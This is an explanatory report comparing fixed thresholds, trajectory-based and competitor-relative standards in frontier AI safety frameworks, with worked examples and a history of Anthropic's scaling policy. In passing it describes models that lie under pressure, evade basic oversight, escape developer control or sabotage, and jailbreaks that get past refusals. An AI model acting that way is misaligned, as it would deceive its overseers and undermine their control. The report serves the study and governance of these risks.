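# Absolute risk thresholds and trajectory-based standards in frontier AI safety commitments

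## Two ways to say how safe an AI developer must be

A frontier safety commitment is a public promise by an AI company about how it will keep its most capable models from causing severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or slipping out of the company's control. These promises come from frontier developers, which are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Each has published a document that describes the dangers it watches for and the safeguards it will use against them. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from a model of a given capability, such as a filter against misuse, monitoring, or security that stops thieves from copying the model.

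Any such promise needs a standard of "safe enough", and there are two main ways to set one. A company can set in advance a level of capability or risk that it will not exceed without specified safeguards. Or it can promise to advance safety work in step with capability, and to delay further capability advances when safety work falls behind. The earliest documents contain traces of both standards, but the same model can meet one and fail the other.

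### Where the practice began

The idea came from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and was still called ARC Evals in 2023. It proposed that developers write "responsible scaling policies" ("scaling" is the industry's word for making models more capable). METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) explains that in such a policy, a developer states what level of capability its present protections can handle and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to continue. METR wanted the policy to name the test results that would count as danger signs, and wanted developers to be ready to pause if protections could not catch up. It hoped this would appeal both to people who feared catastrophe and to people who thought the worry premature, because development would stop only if tests found something dangerous. It expected voluntary promises to be insufficient,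 and offered them as a first step and a trial run for regulation.

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind on 19 September 2023, modelling it loosely on the US government's biosafety levels, which are graded rules for handling dangerous biological materials (Anthropic, 2023). It placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2, which covered models that showed early signs of dangerous abilities but were too unreliable for these to matter much. A level 3 model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show early signs of being able to copy itself and operate without human help. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by a model. Level 3 required much stronger security and misuse prevention, and Anthropic pledged to pause if it could scale its models faster than it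 could meet these requirements. It left level 4 undefined but promised to define it before training any level 3 model.

Governments took up the idea within weeks. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), written for the first international AI safety summit, listed "responsible capability scaling" first among nine practices for companies to consider. At the next summit, in Seoul on 21 May 2024, sixteen companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The text, reproduced in the document archive AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), committed each signatory to publishing a framework by the following summit, in France. The framework had to set out the thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless the company adequately reduced them. The signatories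 promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

This promise is strong, but it leaves a large gap because the companies choose their own thresholds. They may define them by capability, estimated risk, the safeguards in place or other factors. The text does state that it should be possible to assess whether a company has breached a threshold. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, welcomed the pledge in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), but noted that other regulation would have to accompany it.

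By December 2025, twelve companies had published a policy, and nine of those policies contained capability thresholds, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Six signatories of the Seoul commitments, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, still had no framework on METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must cover how the developer defines and assesses its thresholds for catastrophic risk, but the developer chooses where they lie. The type of standard a company picks for itself can therefore now carry legal weight. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses its title as a name for this approach, in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for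 it, and public bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have followed with similar legal frameworks.

### Three kinds of rule

To compare the types, let C be a model's capability, S the strength of its safeguards, and R the risk that remains, which combines the likelihood of harm with its severity. R rises as C increases and falls as S increases.

A **fixed threshold**, or absolute threshold, is a level of capability or risk, set in advance, whose crossing triggers a required response. It comes in two forms:

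- *Capability threshold:* if C reaches C\*, then S must reach S\*. Anthropic's level 3 is an example.
- *Risk threshold:* R must stay below R\*. In US aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour.

The aviation figure comes from Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). They think risk thresholds are the more principled form but harder to apply, because estimates of AI risk are still so unreliable. They recommend that companies choose an R\* first, use it to help set C\*, and then rely mostly on C\*. When they wrote, companies had capability thresholds but did not appear to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept.

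A **trajectory-based standard** ties permitted capability growth to progress in safety, whatever the starting level. (The field has no established term, so this report uses its own.) One version requires S to grow at least as fast as C from each model to the next. Another bars the developer from building or using the next, more capable model until safety work has caught up or a set time has passed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for this general kind of pacing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and the company has since adopted a 14-day waiting period before it uses a new frontier model in research on improving later ones.

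A series of fixed thresholds can also make safeguards (S) rise with capability (C), but it specifies in advance how strong safeguards must be at each level of capability. A trajectory-based standard governs only changes in S and C, so it accepts whatever balance between them the developer started with. Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause when scaling "outstrips" safety sounds like a rule about pace, but it is a fixed threshold because Anthropic had to keep up with a written set of requirements for each level.

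A **competitor-relative standard** judges a model by the risk it adds to what rival models already create, so R may not exceed the risk from rivals by more than some margin. The baseline moves every time a rival releases something. A fixed threshold can also use a baseline, but that baseline stays the same. Under OpenAI's framework, for example, the test is whether a model gives novices meaningful help towards a biological weapon compared with the tools available in 2021. In 2023 Anthropic excluded other companies' language models from its baseline to avoid a "race to the bottom". METR did suggest an escape clause for a cautious developer whose rivals were rushing ahead, but a developer that invoked it would have to tell its board, its staff and the state that its own scaling was no longer safe, whereas under a competitor-relative standard it could report that it had passed.

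### One model, different verdicts

Suppose that C and S each had a numerical scale, and that risk, R, were C divided by S. Neither is true of real models, but these assumptions make it easier to see how the rules differ. A developer's last model had C = 40 and S = 20, so R was 2. Its new model has C = 60 and S = 30. The capability threshold is C\* = 50, and the safeguards required there are S\* = 40. The risk threshold is R\* = 1.25, the risk of a model with exactly those values (50 divided by 40). The riskiest rival model on the market has R = 1.9, and the competitor-relative standard allows up to 0.2 more than that.

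| Rule | Applied to the new model | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | C is past 50, so S must be at least 40; it is 30 | Fails |
| Risk threshold | R is 2; the limit is 1.25 | Fails |
| Trajectory-based standard | C grew by 50%, and so did S | Passes |
| Competitor-relative standard | R is 2; the limit is 1.9 + 0.2 = 2.1 | Passes |

The trajectory-based standard permits the new model because C and S grew by the same percentage, so their ratio, and therefore the risk, is still 2. The standard doesn't require the developer to reduce that risk, even if 2 was already too high. If risk in fact rises faster than capability, say with the square of C, the same growth makes the new model 50% riskier than the old one.

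A second, more careful developer had C = 40 and S = 40 for its last model. Its new model has C = 48 with the same safeguards, so R has risen from 1 to 1.2. This model is below both C\* and R\*, and it is a good deal safer than the first developer's, but it fails the trajectory-based standard because capability grew by 20% and safeguards did not grow at all. A defender of the standard could reply that it should fail this model, because the developer is using up its safety margin, and that a rule about pace catches this early, while a fixed threshold gives no warning until a model is close to it.

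The capability threshold also misses increases in risk after a developer has crossed it. Once a developer has S = 40 in place, it can raise C from 50 to 100 without having to add safeguards, which doubles R to 2.5. Only a second, higher threshold or a working estimate of R would prevent this. Under the competitor-relative standard, an unchanged model can pass at one time and fail at another. If the rival with R = 1.9 withdrew its product and the next riskiest had R = 1.5, the limit would drop to 1.7 and the first developer's model would fail.

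### What counts as gaming

These rules are of little use if developers can game them, that is, satisfy a rule's wording or measure without delivering the safety it was meant to secure. For example, Koessler and colleagues point out that a risk threshold may give companies a reason to produce artificially low risk estimates.

Revision can be honest, and everyone involved in the early policies expected to rewrite them. When Anthropic (2023) announced its own, it called the commitments a "current best guess" that would almost certainly need correcting, and the UK government expected companies to refine their thresholds periodically. METR's *Published company policies* now includes nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from 1.0 to 3.4, but the number alone is not evidence of bad faith. How a policy is changed matters more. The Seoul signatories promised to explain changes of approach publicly,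 with reasons, and METR had warned from the start against rushed or opaque changes.

A developer can also test in good faith, find nothing, and be wrong. The UK government thought it unlikely that anyone could define a set of tests that would detect every identified risk reliably enough.

Gaming, error and revision can all lead to the same release. The first developer's model has a true capability of 60 against a threshold of 50. If the developer tested the model half-heartedly, got a score of 49 and stopped looking, that is gaming. If it used the best methods anyone had, got the same 49 and learned of a better method a year later, that is error. If it found good evidence that the real danger begins at 65, moved the threshold there and published its reasons, that is revision. In each case the developer releases the model with S at 30, and an outsider who sees only the release cannot tell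 which happened, because the cases differ in what the developer knew or deliberately avoided finding out.

The UK government suggested that thresholds should be specific enough for several observers with the same information to agree on whether a model had met them. Most frameworks do not meet this standard. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assessed twelve of them, found the commitments so vague that it was hard to determine whether companies had kept them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found fuller frameworks from five leading developers, but some still lacked numerical thresholds or genuinely independent audits. Such vagueness would make it very hard to detect a developer gaming its commitments, though it doesn't show that any developer is doing so.

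It is not obvious whether a threshold fixed in advance or a required pace is easier for a determined developer to game. A developer with a fixed threshold knows exactly which score to stay under, while one with a required pace has two quantities to measure and a starting point to choose.

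## How fixed capability and risk thresholds work

Setting a fixed threshold is one step in a longer procedure. The developer begins with a threat model, which describes how someone could use an AI model to cause severe harm, or how the model could cause it unaided. The developer derives a threshold from the threat model, tests each new AI model against it, and puts the required safeguards in place if the model has crossed it. It then decides whether to go on training the model or release it. If the threat model omits a danger, that danger will not trigger any of the later steps.

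Two documents set out these steps in detail. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is dated 15 April 2025, and OpenAI was still applying it to new models in September 2026. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which governs the models built by Google DeepMind, reached version 3.1 on 17 April 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, found that it was still the newest edition on Google DeepMind's list five months later. In 2025, xAI instead wrote its limits as benchmark scores.

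### From threat model to threshold

OpenAI calls a harm severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It tracks a capability only if the capability could plausibly lead to severe harm and can be measured. The harm must also have been impossible to cause with the tools available in 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

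Three types of capability currently qualify: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Persuasion did not meet the criteria, and OpenAI now handles it under other policies. OpenAI also moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a lower category for further research, partly because so much of the relevant knowledge is classified that the company cannot fully study the risk.

OpenAI sets two thresholds for each capability it tracks. A model at the High level significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, while a model at the Critical level opens a new route without ready precedent. Google's main thresholds are its "critical capability levels". Each is the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm along a foreseeable path if nobody added protections.

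| Danger | OpenAI, High | OpenAI, Critical | Google, critical capability level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Gives novices meaningful help to create a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole production cycle without human help | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" (also covers nuclear and radiological weapons) |
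| Cyberattacks | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm at severe scale |
| AI research | Is worth a very able mid-career engineer as assistant to every OpenAI researcher | Is a superhuman research scientist, or produces a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Two levels: has sped up AI progress substantially; can fully automate any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at similar cost |

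Google has a further, exploratory level for models that can systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. In version 3.1 it also added two "tracked capability levels" for harm that is significant but not severe. One covers weapons, and the other covers models that understand their own situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google could not rule out them significantly undermining human control.

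Most of these thresholds depend on words such as "meaningful" and "substantially", which leave room for judgement. Google does not quantify severe harm. The clearest exception is OpenAI's numerical threshold for AI research. By that measure, a model would be Critical if it helped OpenAI repeat the step from its o1 model to its o3 model in about four weeks, one fifth of the original time, and if that pace then lasted for months. Anyone with the company's records could check this, but only after AI research had been running at five times its old speed for some time. OpenAI therefore also uses an earlier sign, the arrival of a superhuman research scientist, which is much harder to define.

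Google's wording also blurs the distinction between a capability threshold and a risk threshold. To decide whether a model adds "expected harm at severe scale", Google has to estimate what the model can do, how many people would try to misuse it, and how much damage they would do.

### Testing a model against the threshold

OpenAI uses two types of test. Automated evaluations measure rough proxies for a dangerous capability, and OpenAI decides in advance what score on each would suggest that a model has reached the threshold. For biological weapons, these tests cover five stages of an attack: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. "Deep dives" are slower and can include laboratory studies, outside assessors and experts who try to get dangerous help from the model.

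The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, which considers all the evidence. After a high score, the group can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a deep dive.

The tests are meant to measure what a determined attacker could get from a model, which may be far more than an ordinary user sees. OpenAI therefore tests a version that almost never refuses dangerous requests, at its most capable settings and with the best supporting software available. It still treats the result as a lower bound, because people keep finding ways to get more out of existing models, so a model that scores just below a threshold may already be above it.

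OpenAI's assessment of Astra, the first model it placed at the Critical level, shows why a benchmark score is seldom enough to decide whether a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The company worried that Astra had seen the test material in training, so it built a new version from 20 recently disclosed flaws. It also had experts test Astra against a hardened browser and operating system, where the model found unknown flaws and combined them into working attacks. This is very close to what the Critical threshold describes.

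Google sets an "alert threshold" slightly below each critical level, meant to catch a model that might cross the critical level before the next full assessment. When a model reaches the alert threshold, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level and prepares a response. The response can include moving the alert threshold if Google decides that the risk is acceptable and the critical level is still distant.

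Google carries out a full assessment before a new model's first external release. It repeats the assessment for a later version only if that version has gained enough capability to undermine the earlier case for accepting the risk. Google can skip the assessment for a small release to trusted testers if its governance body accepts the remaining risk.

To judge whether its models have reached the threshold for AI research, Google looks at its own progress as well as test scores. Weapons tests need a safety margin because a terrorist group might work much harder than Google to get weapons advice from a model. But Google doesn't expect anyone to work much harder than its own staff at using its models to speed up AI research, so if the models have not sped up Google's research, they have probably not reached the threshold. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) applied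 this reasoning and found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI was automating some parts of it. The argument is sensible, but outsiders cannot easily check the evidence because it is internal to Google.

### Required safeguards and the decision

Once a model reaches OpenAI's High level in biology, the company must protect it against theft and must have safeguards against misuse before releasing it. In cybersecurity, the company must also guard against the model's own misbehaviour before using it internally on a large scale. For AI self-improvement, the High level requires only protection against theft.

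At the Critical level, OpenAI requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. Version 2 does not specify these safeguards, but OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. In the notation used earlier, OpenAI fixed C\* and left S\* blank. This is stricter than having no rule, but OpenAI would have to write the standard when it had the most to lose from delay.

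To decide whether a High or Critical model is safe enough, OpenAI staff write a report that lists the ways harm could occur, the safeguards against each, how well those safeguards work and what risk remains. The Safety Advisory Group then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It can recommend release, ask for more testing or propose other conditions. OpenAI's leadership, overseen by a board committee, makes the final decision and can reject the recommendation.

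The capability threshold determines when OpenAI must make this assessment, and a judgement about the remaining risk determines what happens next. That judgement works like a risk threshold, except that OpenAI has not said what R\* is.

Under Google's process, a model that reaches a critical level needs a "safety case", a structured argument that safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. A governance body must accept that argument before release. Google describes its assessments as partly subjective and says that safeguards should be proportionate, "balancing safety with innovation".

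Google is more specific about security. It uses a scale from the research organisation RAND to rate how well a developer protects its model weights, the files needed to run a model. It recommends an enhanced version of level 2 for the weapons, cyber and manipulation thresholds, level 3 for a model that substantially speeds up AI research, and level 4 for one that can automate that research. Google may accept weaker security if it judges that adequate or thinks the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

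The two companies differ most over training. Under OpenAI's framework, a Critical model can bring development to a halt. Google requires safeguards against misuse only for external release. Its safeguards for AI research also apply to high-risk internal uses, such as building the company's security systems. For further training, Google requires only adequate security for the weights. The difference matters if a model might misbehave while still in the laboratory.

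### Thresholds written as benchmark scores

xAI's framework of August 2025 replaced some of this judgement with numbers. It allowed release if a model was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure, and if it answered fewer than one in twenty "restricted queries", meaning requests for dangerous help. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique published soon afterwards, quotes both limits and calls them nearly meaningless.

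An advantage of numerical limits is that two people with the same test results will agree on whether a model passed. But the MASK limit's connection to severe harm is unclear. A model passes if it lies in 49% of cases and fails if it lies in 51%, and neither result shows how likely the model is to escape its developer's control. The one-in-twenty limit is more closely related to severe harm because it measures how well a safeguard works. However, as the same critique points out, xAI did not specify whether that limit applied to jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's refusals.

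xAI still used discretion in applying its numeric limit. When it released Grok Code Fast 1, a model for programming, it wrote that the MASK results raised no serious concerns because few people would use the model as a general assistant. The limit in its framework had no exception for programming models.

An earlier draft from xAI included specific capability thresholds. The company removed them from the final version, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* records, and by then its Grok 4 model had exceeded the draft's limits for cyber capability. This does not establish why xAI removed them. xAI (2025) revised the document in December to comply with California's new law, and xAI (2026) issued another version, effective 30 June. The 2025 figures therefore illustrate how such a rule works, but they are not a guide to what xAI accepts today.

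### Deriving a capability threshold from a tolerated risk

None of these thresholds comes with a calculation justifying its level. This is the main reason Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds are the more principled type. If a company first decides how much harm it will tolerate, it can compare very different dangers and spend its safety budget where it reduces risk most. It also has less freedom to decide, after building a promising model, that the model's risk is acceptable. And it can replace a safeguard with a better one without rewriting the rule.

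A risk threshold is hard to apply partly because a general-purpose model has so many uses, good and bad, that even listing the ways it might cause harm is difficult. Someone also has to decide how much danger to accept for the benefits, how much weight to give the cost of safeguards, and how to handle uncertainty in all of these. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimate claim to make these decisions.

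Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend deriving the capability threshold C\* from the risk threshold R\*. A company maps how a model's capabilities could lead to harm, then works out at what capability the risk would exceed R\* and which safeguards would bring it back down. They want the risk figure to inform the choice of C\* but not determine it.

As an invented example, suppose that ten groups a year attempt a biological attack, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. The chance of a successful attack is then about 1 in 10,000 a year. If society will tolerate an additional 1 in 10,000 because of AI, the total may rise to 2 in 10,000, so a model may at most double each group's chance of success.

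More generally, if *n* is the number of attempts a year, *p* is the chance that each succeeds without the model, and *T* is the tolerated increase, the largest permitted multiple is approximately 1 + *T* / (*n* × *p*). Nobody knows *n* or *p* precisely, so the table keeps *T* at 1 in 10,000 and allows for tenfold errors in the other inputs.

| Attempts a year | Chance of success per attempt | Chance of an attack per year without AI | Largest permitted multiple |
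|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 2 |
| 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 11 |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 1.01 |
| 1 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 101 |

A tenfold error in one input changes the limit from "no more than double" to either "no more than 10% better" or "no more than eleven times better". If both inputs are wrong by that much in the same direction, the limit could be as low as a 1% improvement or as high as a hundredfold one. Almost any useful reference tool would exceed the 1% limit, while a model could greatly help terrorists and still stay within the hundredfold limit.

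The model might also encourage more groups to try. If the number of attempts rose from 10 to 15, the permitted multiple would fall from 2 to about 1.3. Severity also matters. If a successful attack would kill 10,000 people, the tolerated increase amounts to one expected death a year. If it would kill 100,000, *T* would have to be cut to 1 in 100,000 to keep the increase at one expected death, and the permitted multiple would drop to 1.1.

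The next problem is making "at most double" testable. Suppose an attack has five stages, as in OpenAI's tests, and a group has a 10% chance of getting through each, which gives the original 1 in 100,000 chance of overall success. A model that raised the chance to 11.5% at every stage would double the chance of overall success. A trial would need more than 6,000 people working with the model and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting such a small difference at any one stage. A model that doubled the chance at a single stage, from 10% to 20%, would add the same risk, but a trial with about 200 people on each side could detect it. A practical capability threshold might therefore forbid a doubling at any one stage, but it would miss a model that helped a little at every stage.

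The same arithmetic can set a standard for safeguards. Suppose that a model without safeguards would make success ten times as likely. If a fraction *f* of groups still get this help despite the safeguards, the average multiple is 1 + 9*f*, which stays within the limit of 2 as long as *f* is no more than one in nine. xAI's limit of one answer in twenty is lower than that, but it applies to queries rather than groups. If each query had an independent one-in-twenty chance of an answer, and one answer were enough, a group would have a 14% chance of getting help within three attempts, which is more than one in nine.

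These inputs are too uncertain for the calculation to produce a reliable exact threshold. It can still be worth doing, because two people who disagree about where to set a threshold may find that they actually disagree about how many groups attempt attacks, which they can investigate.

### Numerical limits in nuclear power and aviation

Other dangerous industries use numbers like these. Koessler and colleagues report that the UK nuclear industry treats a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as "unacceptable" and one below 1 in a million as "broadly acceptable". Between those limits, operators must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Aviation has a single limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours. US nuclear regulators, who use risk thresholds to work out which safety measures are adequate, come closest to what Koessler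 and colleagues propose for AI.

Engineers estimate a one-in-a-billion chance of failure per flight hour from the failure rates of individual parts, because a new aircraft would have to fly for about a billion hours to show one failure. Parts fail much more often, so engineers can record how frequently pumps, valves and sensors break down in testing and in service, then calculate how often several would fail together. If an aircraft can fly on any one of three independent systems, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the chance of losing all three in the same hour is one in a billion.

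The weak point is the assumption that the failures are independent. If a single fault, such as a fire, disables all three systems once in a million hours, the true risk is about a thousand times the calculated risk. Accident investigations are valuable because they uncover such shared causes, which engineers can then add to the model.

AI developers have some data on how often individual safeguards fail. In OpenAI's tests, for instance, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed cyber requests that used jailbreaks, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But developers lack data on how often people attempt catastrophic attacks with AI, how many would succeed, and which safeguards would fail together. Unlike valves, safeguards also face attackers who adapt, and a jailbreak that works once will soon be in wide use.

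Each new model may also behave differently from the last, so old failure rates may not carry over. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, gives this as the reason it is hard to make safety arguments for AI as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. Those industries also learned much of what they know from accidents. If the first major AI accident were irreversible, there would be no chance to learn from it.

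### Risk tiers in the EU's Code of Practice

European law requires developers to be more explicit about which risks they accept. The EU's AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". A company can show that it complies by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) and giving the EU's AI Office a framework that meets the Code's requirements.

Under the Code's safety and security chapter, a developer must define risk tiers for four named dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The developer must base the tiers on what a model can do, but may add estimates of risk or evidence of how the model tends to behave. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the level the model has reached. For other dangers, the developer may use different criteria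 if tiers are unsuitable.

The developer must then explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable, and why this method is sound. It must include a safety margin for error and future changes. It may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must take further measures, which can include withholding the model or withdrawing it from the market.

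Companies still write these fixed thresholds themselves, since the Code does not state what level of risk is acceptable. But the requirement to include a tier the model has not reached is useful when a model reaches the top of a company's scale, as Astra did in cybersecurity, because the company must then describe a higher level of risk. Companies have begun to adapt to the law. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how its practices fit the Code and California's law, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as their foundation. METR (2025) wrote a sample framework based mainly on the Code, with a section on risk tiers, and warned that it did not believe the document would reduce risks to acceptable levels.

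### How twelve frameworks scored on risk tolerance

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published in December 2025, is the most detailed comparison of company frameworks. Researchers at SaferAI, an AI risk management non-profit, scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing the process. One researcher made the first assessment in each area, and two others reviewed all the scores. Firm commitments scored higher than statements that a company "may consider" something.

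Anthropic scored highest at 34%, just ahead of OpenAI at 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20%, xAI 16%, and Cohere 8%, the lowest score. The median was 18%.

Every company scored below 25% on risk tolerance, where 25% meant that a company had partly addressed the subject with limited information. The researchers looked for a clear statement of the most risk a company would accept in each area, such as an amount of economic damage from cyberattacks or a number of deaths from biological weapons. They also accepted a description in words, such as a scenario, so the low scores do not simply reflect a lack of numbers. OpenAI's definition of severe harm, for example, states how many deaths would count as severe, but not what chance of those deaths the company would accept.

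Numerical limits did not raise xAI's overall risk analysis score much. The company scored 21%, the same as Google DeepMind, which had no comparable limits.

The scores rate written frameworks, and a company may do more or less than it has written down. xAI had promised to share evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual place to publish them. The researchers also checked whether a framework contained a given element, not how well the company had designed it, so a threshold set far too high could still score well. SaferAI disclosed that it had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The scores predate the framework versions that Google and xAI issued in 2026.

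The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best existing answer to every criterion. It would score 75% on governance but only 39% on risk analysis, the lowest of the four areas. Companies could improve their governance a great deal by copying one another, but none of them yet had a good answer to how much risk is acceptable.

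## What happened when models came close to the thresholds

Anthropic has had a safety policy longer than any other frontier developer, and it keeps a dated log of changes to the policy, usually with reasons. This makes it the best case for studying what happens to a fixed threshold as models approach it. Since 2023, Anthropic has strengthened its safeguards because it could no longer show that its models were below one threshold. It has also rewritten several other thresholds and, in November 2026, announced that it had met one of them.

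### What the 2024 policy required

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force from 15 October 2024, had two capability thresholds. A model would cross the weapons threshold if it could significantly help people who have basic technical training to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It would cross the AI research threshold if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic or cause a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress.

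Anthropic put the burden of proof on itself. Its staff had to assess a model fully once it had four times the "effective compute" of the last model they had fully assessed, or once six months of other improvements had built up. (Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms.) They then had to make a case that the model was well below each threshold. If they could not do so for a threshold, Anthropic would treat the model as having crossed it.

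A model that crossed the weapons threshold needed level 3 safeguards. These had to withstand persistent attempts at misuse and protect the model's weights from criminals, terrorists and corporate spies, though not from a state that specifically targeted Anthropic. If the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic could use interim measures that were equally strong. If it could not do that either, it would withdraw the model from use or, if the weights were not secure enough, delete them. It also promised that, until it could secure a model, it would not train another as capable.

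By then Anthropic had loosened parts of its 2023 policy. Early signs that a model could copy itself and operate without human help no longer triggered level 3 safeguards, only further tests and faster preparation. Anthropic no longer believed that these abilities, at the levels it first considered, needed such strong protection. It also dropped a rule that tests must leave a sixfold margin of effective compute below a threshold, because it could not predict capabilities that precisely. And it extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six. Anthropic had missed the three-month deadline by three days, and said the longer interval would prevent rushed testing.

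### Tests that could no longer rule a capability out

The weapons threshold worked as intended at first. In May 2025 Anthropic turned on level 3 safeguards for the relevant models, including filters that block dangerous requests and answers. It did this as a precaution, without being sure that any model had crossed the threshold. In its account of the 2026 rewrite, Anthropic says the policy led it to build better filters than it otherwise would have.

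Anthropic had expected a clearer signal. Its models now passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the passes were not strong evidence that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

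An invented example shows how a test stops being informative. Suppose an evaluator thinks a model is equally likely to be dangerous or harmless, and a dangerous model passes a test 95% of the time. The table shows how the result should change the evaluator's estimate, depending on how often harmless models pass.

| Share of harmless models that pass | Chance the model is dangerous if it passes | Chance the model is dangerous if it fails |
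|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 5% |
| 90% | 51% | 33% |

Both a pass and a fail on a dangerous-capability test are informative when few harmless models pass. But models have improved at the skills the test measures, whether or not they can help anyone build a weapon. Once nearly all harmless models pass, the evaluator learns almost nothing from a pass.

The AI research threshold was similarly hard to apply. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was not as capable as an entry-level researcher, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway, as it had promised to do for its stronger models.

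A rule that treats a threshold as crossed when there is doubt is workable while the required safeguards are practical, as level 3 safeguards proved to be. It is much harder to follow when nobody knows how to build the next set. Anthropic pointed to RAND's highest level of security for model weights, which RAND described as "currently not possible". In that situation, an inconclusive test could force a company to stop development with no way to restart.

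### What became conditional in 2026

Two weeks after the Opus 4.6 decision, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. It gave three reasons: the ambiguity of the thresholds, a political climate hostile to regulation, and higher-level requirements that one company could hardly meet alone. It said it could have defined the higher levels to be easy to satisfy, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

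The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The table compares the 2024 policy with version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective from 8 July.

| Subject | October 2024 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Help with weapons for people with basic training | Level 3 safeguards required | Anthropic will maintain or improve its level 3 safeguards |
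| AI research | At least level 3 security, with stronger security and a case about misaligned goals expected | A list of company measures; security against leading states is a recommendation for the industry |
| Capability that tests cannot rule out | Treat the model as past the threshold | Report whether Anthropic believes it has crossed |
| Safeguards not ready | Interim measures, then withdrawal, deletion of weights or a training pause | No general duty to pause; some duties to delay depend on competitors |
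| Future safeguards | Anthropic to set requirements for the next level | Public goals that Anthropic grades itself against |
| Published evidence | Summaries of capability and safeguard reports | A Risk Report every three to six months, with outside review in some cases |

The firmest promises in the 2026 policy are mostly procedural. Anthropic must publish Risk Reports that assess the absolute risk from its models after safeguards, and must explain why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. It must acknowledge significant risks even when competitors' models add to them. It must also brief the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the company, and protect staff who report violations.

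The stronger safety measures are recommendations that Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally. Its own goals, in a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap, are "not hard commitments". It also wrote that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the policy does not cover, which leaves the decision to the company.

The old policy was not absolute. In 2024 Anthropic reserved the right to lower its requirements if a competitor crossed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. But by default Anthropic had to stop, and it needed a reason to make an exception. Under the 2026 policy, it can usually continue if it explains its decision.

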